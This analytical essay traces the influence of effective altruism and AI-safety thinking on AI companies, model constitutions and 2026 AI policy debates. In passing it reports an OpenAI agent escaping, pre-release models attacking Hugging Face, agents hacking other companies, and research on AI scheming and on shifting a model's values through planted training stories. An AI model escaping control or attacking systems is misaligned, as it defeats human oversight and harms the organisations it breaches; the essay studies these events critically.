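In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general funding instead, with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joining OpenAI's board. It expected the partnership to be more beneficial than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems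 and good basic research.

Open Philanthropy defended the size of the grant by saying it was willing to invest heavily for "a relatively small chance of very large impact". It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy's philosophy supplied the premises for the grant, which would make little sense without expected value reasoning and the belief that transformative AI might come soon.

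The effect on OpenAI is harder to establish. The grant was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million the non-profit collected in donations. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and the donor's share of the budget soon became trivial. OpenAI built a strong safety team, though Dario Amodei, who led much of that work, had joined before the grant.

Amodei was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties created a potential conflict of interest, and Open Philanthropy disclosed them when it announced the grant. Some of OpenAI's researchers already shared Open Philanthropy's ideas, so the donor was not simply bringing new ideas into the company.

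### Anthropic's staff and funders

Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI employees. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, of $580 million, in 2022. All three men had given or pledged large sums to reduce risks from AI. Anthropic's promise to put safety first appealed to investors with such beliefs, so it could raise about $700 million from them before it had a product. Amazon then invested $8 billion by the end of 2024.

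The founders' philosophy also affected how they organised the company. Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares and can choose a majority of Anthropic's board. The first five trustees included Zach Robinson, who was running Effective Ventures US, an umbrella charity for effective altruism, and Kanika Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, a global health charity that GiveWell has supported. The trust lets people outside the company overrule its investors, but it has influence only if the trustees are willing to do so.

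Daniela Amodei, who married Karnofsky, said of effective altruism in *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, and all the company's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Her denial may be honest, because people can accept many of a movement's ideas and have friends in it without wanting the label. The movement's influence therefore extends beyond people who call themselves effective altruists, but not necessarily to everyone with a friend or spouse in it.

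### How AI safety became a field

The AI companies needed staff as well as founders. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how a small group of people worried about AI became a profession. They call this group an "epistemic community", meaning its members share values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their study as an ethnography of forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the research began in 2022 with the grants of Bankman-Fried's Future Fund and the career website 80,000 Hours.

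Ahmed and colleagues identify four channels through which the community grows and spreads its ideas:

- **Online communities and career advice.** A computer science student might join a campus reading group, follow the debates on a forum and find a job through 80,000 Hours, which has advertised posts at OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **Forecasting.** Estimates of when AGI will arrive turn a general worry into a deadline. Someone who expects it within five years has a reason to change jobs now.
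- **Research papers.** Authors often post their work on forums without waiting for peer review, so others can build on it within days.
- **Prizes.** Competitions pay newcomers to work on the community's questions. In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its own forecasts about AI.

These channels reinforce one another. A student persuaded by a forecast enters a competition, and a researcher impressed by the entry recommends the student for a job. The system finds talented people quickly, but the same few funders and researchers decide who counts as talented. *Epistemic Norms* mentions the resulting danger of a monoculture and proposes that researchers publish enough of their methods for outsiders to check them.

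Ahmed's study is better evidence of how the community sustains itself than of how it affected AI companies. She studied places where people already shared the ideas, so her findings cannot show how many of a company's employees arrived by these routes or what they would have done otherwise. Some might have gone to work on AI anyway for the salary. In a separate project, Ahmed and her colleagues examined the daily work of alignment researchers, according to Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy. She told Overthink that most of the people she interviewed were earnest and that not all were effective altruists. Some people she had met wore the movement's T-shirts but said they only liked the community.

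The field has since grown a great deal. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. It also describes how closely the field's institutions are connected. The evaluator METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI, later took a senior safety post in the American government, and is married to an adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which makes its criticism of the field more credible, since it has little to gain from it.

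Close ties can distort research as well as hiring. A paper quoted in Transformer compares the evidence for "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with studies of ape language from fifty years ago. Those studies seemed to show apes using language partly because the researchers hoped they would. Academic peer review might catch such errors, but it takes at least three months even at the fastest conferences, and people who expect superintelligence soon are reluctant to wait.

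Influence also runs from the companies to the community. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a computer-assisted analysis of LessWrong, found that the site's discussions of AI risk shifted towards more tangible dangers after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most people posting about AI risk there wrote about the whole range of risks, so the change did not come from one faction replacing another.

### The OpenAI board crisis

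On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Two of the four had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the British arm of Effective Ventures. The investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm had backed OpenAI, blamed the dismissal on the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

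The vote is evidence against that explanation. Toner and McCauley needed two more votes and got them from Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, neither of whom belonged to the movement. If either had sided with Altman and Greg Brockman, the board would have split three to three.

Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the other directors in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He testified in 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board attributed his removal to a breakdown of trust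 rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development, and found that his conduct did not require it.

There is some evidence that beliefs about AI mattered too. In a paper published in October 2023, Toner and her co-authors compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Altman tried to get her off the board. After his dismissal, when executives warned that the company might collapse, she replied that its collapse could be consistent with its mission. A director of an ordinary company would be very unlikely to say this, but in its charter OpenAI had put its duty to humanity first and promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI before it did.

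Distrust of Altman therefore explains the dismissal better than effective altruism does, although a director who believed AI could kill everyone had more reason to care whether its developer told the truth. The older fear of superintelligence had a clearer effect. It was the reason OpenAI had a non-profit board that could dismiss a successful chief executive without consulting investors.

That structure failed within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Many stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and many were also loyal to Altman. He returned, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

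### What the executives write

Public essays also provide evidence about the people who run AI companies. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two each by Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Khosla, Suleyman, the Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and the investor Hemant Taneja. He looked for what he calls the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", excessive trust in technology as the solution to social problems.

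Pérez-Urbina coded individual sentences and gave each text a score. Suppose a 2,000-word text has six sentences that call technology the main driver of progress and four that treat efficiency as the highest value, or three and two per thousand words. The first kind counts double, so the text gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points for the doctrine. He also added points for responses to criticism that reinforced the doctrine, and subtracted them for sentences that contradicted it or acknowledged a risk.

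The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the range was wide. Andreessen's manifesto, which acknowledged no dangers, was among the most one-sided, and a 2023 speech by Amodei on Anthropic's safety policy leaned furthest the other way. Ten texts combined the promise of a near-utopian future with the claim that technology drives progress. In 13 texts, the writer acknowledged some danger and then justified it, played it down or offered a technical remedy.

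The method partly produces this last result because it counts a technical remedy as two points for the doctrine. An engineer who proposed a better test for hidden aims would score as a believer in technology's supremacy, even if the test was what the problem required. A proposed law would count against the doctrine whether or not it would work.

Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. Pérez-Urbina links this to commercial competition, rivalry with China and a reaction against the 2023 calls for safety. But if each author's score were equally likely to rise or fall, five or more of the seven would rise 23% of the time. A text's subject and audience also affect its score. Amodei's low-scoring text was about safety rules, and his higher-scoring one was an essay about the benefits of AI. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences need not reflect a change of conviction and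 that his scores do not measure beliefs.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, read two essays from autumn 2024 much more closely. Altman's "The Intelligence Age" has about 1,000 words and sounds like a prophecy. Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" is ten times as long and full of qualifications. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

| Move | Example |
|---|---|
| Disclaiming the role of prophet, then prophesying | Amodei says that talk of leading people to salvation puts him off, then predicts a doubling of the human lifespan |
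| Presenting AGI as the natural next step in history | Altman places the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages |
| Admitting a risk without changing the conclusion | Altman expects changes to jobs but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" |
| Making the company seem necessary without saying so | Both describe a future that requires the kind of AI their companies build |

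Barkett argues that two competitors would normally try to sound different, so the likeness must come partly from the position their companies occupy. That is plausible, but Altman and Amodei also worked together at OpenAI for years, which may explain some of the likeness. An essay by an AI researcher who doesn't run a company would be a useful comparison. The fourth move is also hard to disprove, because Barkett treats the fact that Amodei hardly mentions Anthropic as a subtler way of promoting it, and praising the company would have been promotion too.

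Amodei distances himself from uploaded minds and space travel, but the doubled lifespan he describes is one of transhumanism's oldest aims. His political hope, an "eternal 1991" in which liberal democracy has won for good, owes more to Fukuyama, a critic of transhumanism. The case made in the essays rests on promises of cures and prosperity for people alive today or their children, rather than on trillions of future people.

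*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) connects such promises to venture capital. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but a promise to transform civilisation at an unspecified date is almost impossible to check, so it can attract investment for years. This explains well why companies like the language. Belsunces Gonçalves goes too far in attributing the language to a longtermist programme that treats regulation as obsolete, because many longtermists have campaigned for stricter regulation of AI.

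None of these three analyses can establish why anyone wrote as they did. A chief executive who sincerely expects AI to cure cancer and one who only wants to reassure investors could publish the same paragraph. Barkett makes no claim about whether the essays persuaded their readers. Companies also select what the public sees. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides.

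### The values written into the models

AI companies now also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and use these documents in training. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. The philosopher Amanda Askell wrote most of the January 2026 version. Joe Carlsmith, who had estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe for Open Philanthropy, wrote significant parts of it.

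The constitution asks Anthropic's model, Claude, to be good and wise, and generally relies on judgement rather than fixed rules. This is close to virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that starts from good character rather than from rules or consequences. But the constitution does not adopt any one moral theory, and it adds a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone build a weapon capable of mass casualties. These prohibitions limit what Claude itself may do but do not require it to minimise the number of such weapons in the world. If helping one terrorist would stop two others, a strict utilitarian might help, but the constitution forbids Claude to.

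The influence of AI safety is clearest in the constitution's order of priorities. When values conflict, Claude should generally put human oversight of AI ahead of its other ethical aims. This is because rationalists worry that training might give a model bad values without anyone, including the model, noticing. A model that resisted correction whenever it felt sure it was right would be dangerous if it was wrong. The constitution also urges extreme caution about giving AI systems power that people could not take back, which is the opposite of successionism.

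OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec document in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) names five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that a model should serve what people value, within firm limits and under human oversight, and ordinarily treat their instructions as the best guide to what they value.

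This approach most resembles political liberalism, in which people choose their own aims and institutions help them pursue those aims without harming others. A longtermist and an accelerationist could both get help with an essay defending their views. The approach also suits a company whose customers hold widely differing views, so commercial interest may explain it just as well as liberal conviction does.

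A model's opinions may differ from those its makers wrote down. *Story Imprinting* (2026) offers some evidence on whether language models favour future people over present ones. The researchers trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one character argued either for safeguarding future generations or for helping people alive today. Incidental details, such as a Yale sweatshirt, linked that character to a university. In one set of stories the characters from elite universities cared most about the future, in another they cared most about the present, and in a third the researchers assigned the universities at random. They then asked each model 16 open questions about moral priorities and 24 that made it choose between two fictional charities.

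| Version of GPT-4.1 | Future-focused answers to open questions | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the stories | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

The original model mostly favoured people alive today, so it had not simply absorbed longtermism from OpenAI or the internet. The stories changed its answers considerably, and it leaned towards whichever view the characters from elite universities held. The researchers think this is because the model represents its own character as similar to such people. Values could therefore enter a model through its training text without any company choosing them.

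However, the charity question is an unreliable measure. Training on stories in which the universities had no connection to either view raised the future-focused share from 16.3% to 69.2%, a far bigger change than the universities produced. GPT-4.1 is also an old model from only one company. To test directly whether the makers' philosophy influences their models, researchers could ask current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same questions before and after the stage of training that gives them their character.

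## What policy proposals assume

The founders of an AI company can act on a philosophy that few people share, but a bill needs votes from people who may never have heard of that philosophy. Its sponsors may therefore support it for reasons that others can reject and still vote for it. One way to find what a proposal assumes is to list what must be true for it to make sense, then check whether someone who rejects longtermism, transhumanism and accelerationism could still believe those things.

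| Proposal | Facts it needs | Values it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and disclosure | AI models can do serious harm, and tests or publicity can reveal the danger in time | Companies should not expose people to dangers they could have found |
| Slowdown | AI may outrun human control, extra time would make it safer, and rivals can slow down too | Avoiding a disaster is worth getting some benefits later |
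| Prohibition | Superintelligence is possible, nobody can make it safe, and a ban would work | Nobody may take this risk on everyone's behalf |
| Deregulation | Rules slow AI down a lot, and people can repair most harm afterwards | Earlier benefits, or a lead over rivals, are worth some extra harm |

### Testing and disclosure

California's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and keep the ability to shut the model down. The bill aimed to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more from events such as a cyberattack on the power grid. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction helped promote it, since the political arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety was a sponsor. But a legislator who had never thought about extinction could support it simply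 because they believed companies should find out whether their products can help someone make a nerve agent.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, disputing its assumption that a model's cost is a good guide to how dangerous it is. He thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is good evidence that the law reflects ordinary moral concern, because a strong longtermist would give very little weight to a disaster that killed 50 people.

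Disclosure laws work only if publicity changes what companies do. Anthropic had supported the state laws, but by June 2026 its *Policy on the AI Exponential* concluded that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" because AI was advancing so fast. In an essay of the same name, Amodei pointed out that models that could hardly write code four years earlier now wrote most of it at the leading companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The Anthropic (2026) framework also recommends that governments make society more resilient to attacks, as do people who see AI as a normal technology.

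Proposals for compulsory testing also assume that somebody can act on the results. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026 did not provide for this. A government agency would have to evaluate each new frontier model (one of the most capable models), but it could not block the release, and the company could go ahead if the agency missed a deadline. If five companies finished models at the same time and the agency could test only three before the deadline, the other two could be released untested.

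The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). One recital of the EU's AI Act lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that plainly comes from AI safety, among the risks to consider. It also lists chemical weapons and discrimination, so there would be reason to inspect models even without the concern about alignment.

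Some lawyers say that the Act's exemption for research puts companies' internal testing beyond its reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Act assumes that AI is harmless until it is released. That assumption is doubtful, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before their release.

### The employees' letter

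The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. Mowshowitz reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures from employees of AI companies a day after its release. The signatories included almost 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The letter warns that AI may soon automate AI research and advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, because society "may need the option to buy time", but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

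People with very different philosophies could accept this. One signatory from OpenAI, who looks forward to a galaxy shared with many superintelligences, made a promise to accelerationist followers to oppose a permanent pause. Daniel Faggella, who hopes that AI will one day succeed humanity, also welcomed the letter. Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants a ban, praised parts of the letter but called it "softpedaling". He complained that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin by praising how the bridge improves commutes.

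This agreement depends partly on vague wording. "Emerging risks" could mean either AI agents that break into other companies' computers or machines that wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity is deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without agreeing on how severe the risks could be.

The letter's main factual claim has some independent support. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but says it is less clear how much this will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be. It still recommends preparing, partly because a public backlash might otherwise produce badly designed rules, such as broad bans on data centres. Someone could accept that argument and still think extinction very unlikely.

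The letter's other main premise is that competition stops any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The comparison fits companies that think the danger is moderate. A company that thought racing would probably kill its own staff and customers would want to stop even if its rivals continued, unless it believed it could build AI more safely than they would.

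Later events weaken the premise a little. By its own account, OpenAI halted work on its strongest models in September after an agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic has put off training its next model for at least six weeks. Companies can evidently withstand short pauses on their own, but this does not show that they could withstand a year-long one.

### Does a slowdown need longtermism?

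Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only a country's living citizens, already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments spend now. A rough calculation supports them. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million. If a slowdown in AI development cost the United States 1% of a year's output, or about $300 billion, preventing about 23,000 deaths would justify that cost. With 340 million Americans, lowering the chance that everyone dies by about 1 in 15,000 would reduce expected deaths by that number.

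The calculation leaves out future people, foreigners and the lives that AI might save. Transhumanist hopes affect the last of these. If AI were about to end death from disease and ageing, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by 0.75 percentage points to be justified, more than a hundred times the reduction that the calculation requires. So someone can support a modest slowdown without longtermism, but people who expect AI to abolish ageing have a much stronger reason to oppose one. Longtermism is needed only to justify a slowdown that would do living people more harm than good, such as one lasting centuries.

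Concern for jobs could also justify a slowdown, because workers would have more time to retrain. But that argument supports slowing the use of AI in offices and factories, whereas the 2026 proposals mostly restrict the development of new frontier models.

### Amodei's outline and OpenAI's limits

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law for frontier companies, which Stanton (2026) summarises in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release. Evaluators would work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access". Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to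 improve later ones, and a further rule would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. The rule's effect depends on how fast AI is advancing. After a 90-day wait, a company that built one much stronger model a year would have nine months to use it for research before the next one. It would have three months if it built one every six months, and none if it built one every three. The rule would therefore restrict companies little if progress were slow and a great deal during an intelligence explosion, so even someone who doubts that an explosion will happen could accept it. However, a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as a much stronger model.

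*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons for not stopping altogether: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", AI has great benefits, and Amodei believes people can build it safely. The first is about national power and the second is mostly about people alive now. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Amodei asserts the third without arguing for it. The criticism is fair because this belief separates him from supporters of a ban. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

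Amodei's first reason also limits how slowly he can go. Parekh reports that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Amodei hopes to protect that lead with tighter controls on chip exports. A critic who expects those controls to fail could reject his outline while accepting everything else in it.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's proposal of the same day has a different moral basis. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls human empowerment and control "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on superintelligence. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's argument that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. This worry depends on valuing self-government, which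 a strict utilitarian would give up if machines governed better.

The proposed limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people's abilities grew. A transhumanist could welcome this, since a treatment that raised human intelligence would also raise the limit on AI. But better education or tools might have the same effect, so the proposal doesn't depend on changing human nature.

The practical premises are weaker. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it. The two also suggest measuring intelligence by perplexity, which misses much of what makes a model capable.

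### Prohibition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason* (November 2026), explains that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The article disputes one of the bill's factual assumptions, that lawmakers can define a banned system without also covering systems that people already use.

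Sanders does not sound like a longtermist. In 2025 his Senate staff estimated that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, and in December 2026 he called AI a "national emergency", according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. But job losses alone would not justify the bill to ban superintelligence, because AI far short of superintelligence could replace many workers. Justifying the ban also requires the premise that nobody could control superintelligence.

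Whether the ban is meant to end also matters. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. This is a slowdown of unknown length, and it adds the moral premise that the public should consent.

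A permanent ban is harder to justify by weighing benefits against risks. If superintelligence would extend people's lives by many centuries, Bostrom's calculation favours building it even at a very high risk of extinction. Longtermism offers little support for a permanent ban either, because Bostrom and other longtermists think that humanity would lose most of its potential if it never developed advanced technology. The best arguments for a permanent ban are that the promised benefits are unrealistic, that the danger is close to certain, or that nobody has the right to risk everyone's lives. Only the last is a moral claim, and humanists make it more often than effective altruists do.

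In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. This ban is close to Amodei's speed limit and to what Narayanan wants governments to regulate, although the three disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy.

### Deregulation and federal override

In 2025 a draft Senate bill would have barred states from passing AI laws for ten years, a policy known as pre-emption. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that the stated aim was to avoid a patchwork of local rules. Amodei replied that ten years was far too long given how fast AI was advancing. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

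The worry about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable, especially for small companies. Suppose each state required a different safety report that took 2,000 hours to write. Fifty reports would occupy about 50 employees for a year, which is roughly 0.5% of OpenAI's staff but more people than many start-ups employ. Laws such as SB 53 avoid most of this problem by covering only the largest developers. The argument also supports a single national law, whether strict or weak, since either would end the patchwork equally well.

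Anthropic's published position is that Congress should override state laws only if it passes a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework, and should leave matters such as child safety to the states. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling". The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that a confidential bill the company had circulated in Congress went further and would have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic then called "not precise enough". Judging the company's policy therefore requires looking at the bills it supports as well as its essays.

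Supporters of deregulation also want speed for its own sake. In his January 2025 order, however, President Trump said that the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence", and gave human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as the aims. None of these aims requires a belief in accelerationism, and his government's later conduct fits the philosophy poorly. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it to have similar capabilities. A government that wanted AI to serve national power had reason to hold both companies back, whereas an accelerationist would have wanted them to go ahead.

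Opposition to regulation is also much older than accelerationism. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the American campaigns of the 1970s to deregulate airlines, trucking and telecommunications. According to the paper, opponents of regulation now cite the light rules of the 1990s internet. Supporters of regulation cite social media, where they think light rules led to a mental health crisis.

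The two examples bear on the premise that people can repair harm afterwards. Carvão and colleagues describe a dilemma that the scholar David Collingridge identified in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. Once they know, it is hard to change. Deregulation is a good choice if the harm is small or reversible, but a very bad one if the harm is extinction.

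### A comparison of three texts

Oldenburg and Papyshev study these assumptions by starting with the camps rather than the proposals. They compare the views in MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022) on the desired future, the preferred social order, the role of science and how much people can change.

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
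| Future | Survival, if the world stops in time | Abundance through constant growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Who should decide | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs and markets | The communities that a technology affects |
| Science and technology | Dangerous once AI takes over the research | Able to solve every material problem | Political, and sometimes better left unbuilt |
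| If nobody acts | AI disempowers or kills everyone | Regulation brings stagnation | Inequality gets worse |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic. This seems too harsh, because each text makes a conditional prediction. An electrician who says that a house will burn down unless the owner replaces the wiring does not think the fire is inevitable. It is more useful to ask whether each prediction is true.

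They find similar determinism in laws. They argue that the AI Act assumes officials can identify risks in advance, and that President Biden's 2023 order assumed more computing power means more danger, because it applied special rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But a government can use such a threshold to decide which models to examine first, much as a tax office checks large companies more often without assuming that they cheat more.

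The sample includes only one text per camp, so the findings may not hold for each camp's other members. Andreessen, for example, represents accelerationism partly because the movement has few formal organisations.

As an alternative, they recommend trying rules on a small scale, recording what goes wrong and revising them. They acknowledge that nobody can revise a rule after extinction, but answer that most AI failures so far have been small enough to learn from. Amodei and MIRI disagree over the same factual question of whether that will remain true.

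### The same fear in Beijing

These fears also appear where few officials hold longtermist or transhumanist views, which suggests that they don't depend on those philosophies. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

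The Party's official philosophy is Marxism, which includes no argument for trillions of future lives or for posthumans. The essay is therefore good evidence that people can fear losing control of AI without holding those moral views. A government that has spent decades preventing any rival centre of power already has reason to dislike the idea of AI becoming one.

It is much weaker evidence that the factual argument arose independently. I. J. Good coined the phrase "intelligence explosion", Chinese readers have had a translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for about ten years, and Chinese scientists have met Western ones to discuss AI risk since 2023. People in Beijing may well have got the forecast from the rationalists without adopting the philosophy that often accompanies it in California.

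The Party may have had other motives. A country that is behind in AI gains if the leader slows down, and China wants a larger role in writing international rules. But its economic planning agency also promised in November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for China's own systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Enforcing those standards would be better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because China's own companies would bear the cost.

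The timing of the *Qiushi* essay suggests that events influenced it. In 2025 Oldenburg and Papyshev described Chinese policy as a plan for economic growth and social stability, with little interest in existential risk. The essay came four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and after the United States had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Such a hotline requires very little philosophical agreement, since each government only has to prefer hearing about the other's accidents to being surprised by them.

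## Effective altruism as a political target in the United States

In Washington, calling people effective altruists has become a way to dismiss their worries about losing control of AI. Chinese officials can have the same worry without being given that label. Effective altruism's first prominent political critics, in 2023, accused the movement of almost the opposite of what the Trump administration now alleges.

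### Fellows in Congress

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in *Politico* in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such staff. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), the three senators who were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main allies on AI legislation each had one of these fellows. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

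Critics thought effective altruism was helping the AI industry, because they feared the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now. By 2026 the main charge against effective altruists was that they wanted to hold the industry back.

Many of the fellows come through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received another $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. For comparison, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows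 for their ideology, and leaves their work to the host offices. Some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

One of the host offices belonged to Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. Many effective altruists want to keep such chips from China, as do national security hawks, so Banks could easily have introduced the bill without a fellow. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

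Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, makes a better objection. He calls it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funders have a stake. This objection holds even if every fellow is honest, because a fellow who hopes for a later job in the same network has a reason not to offend the people in it.

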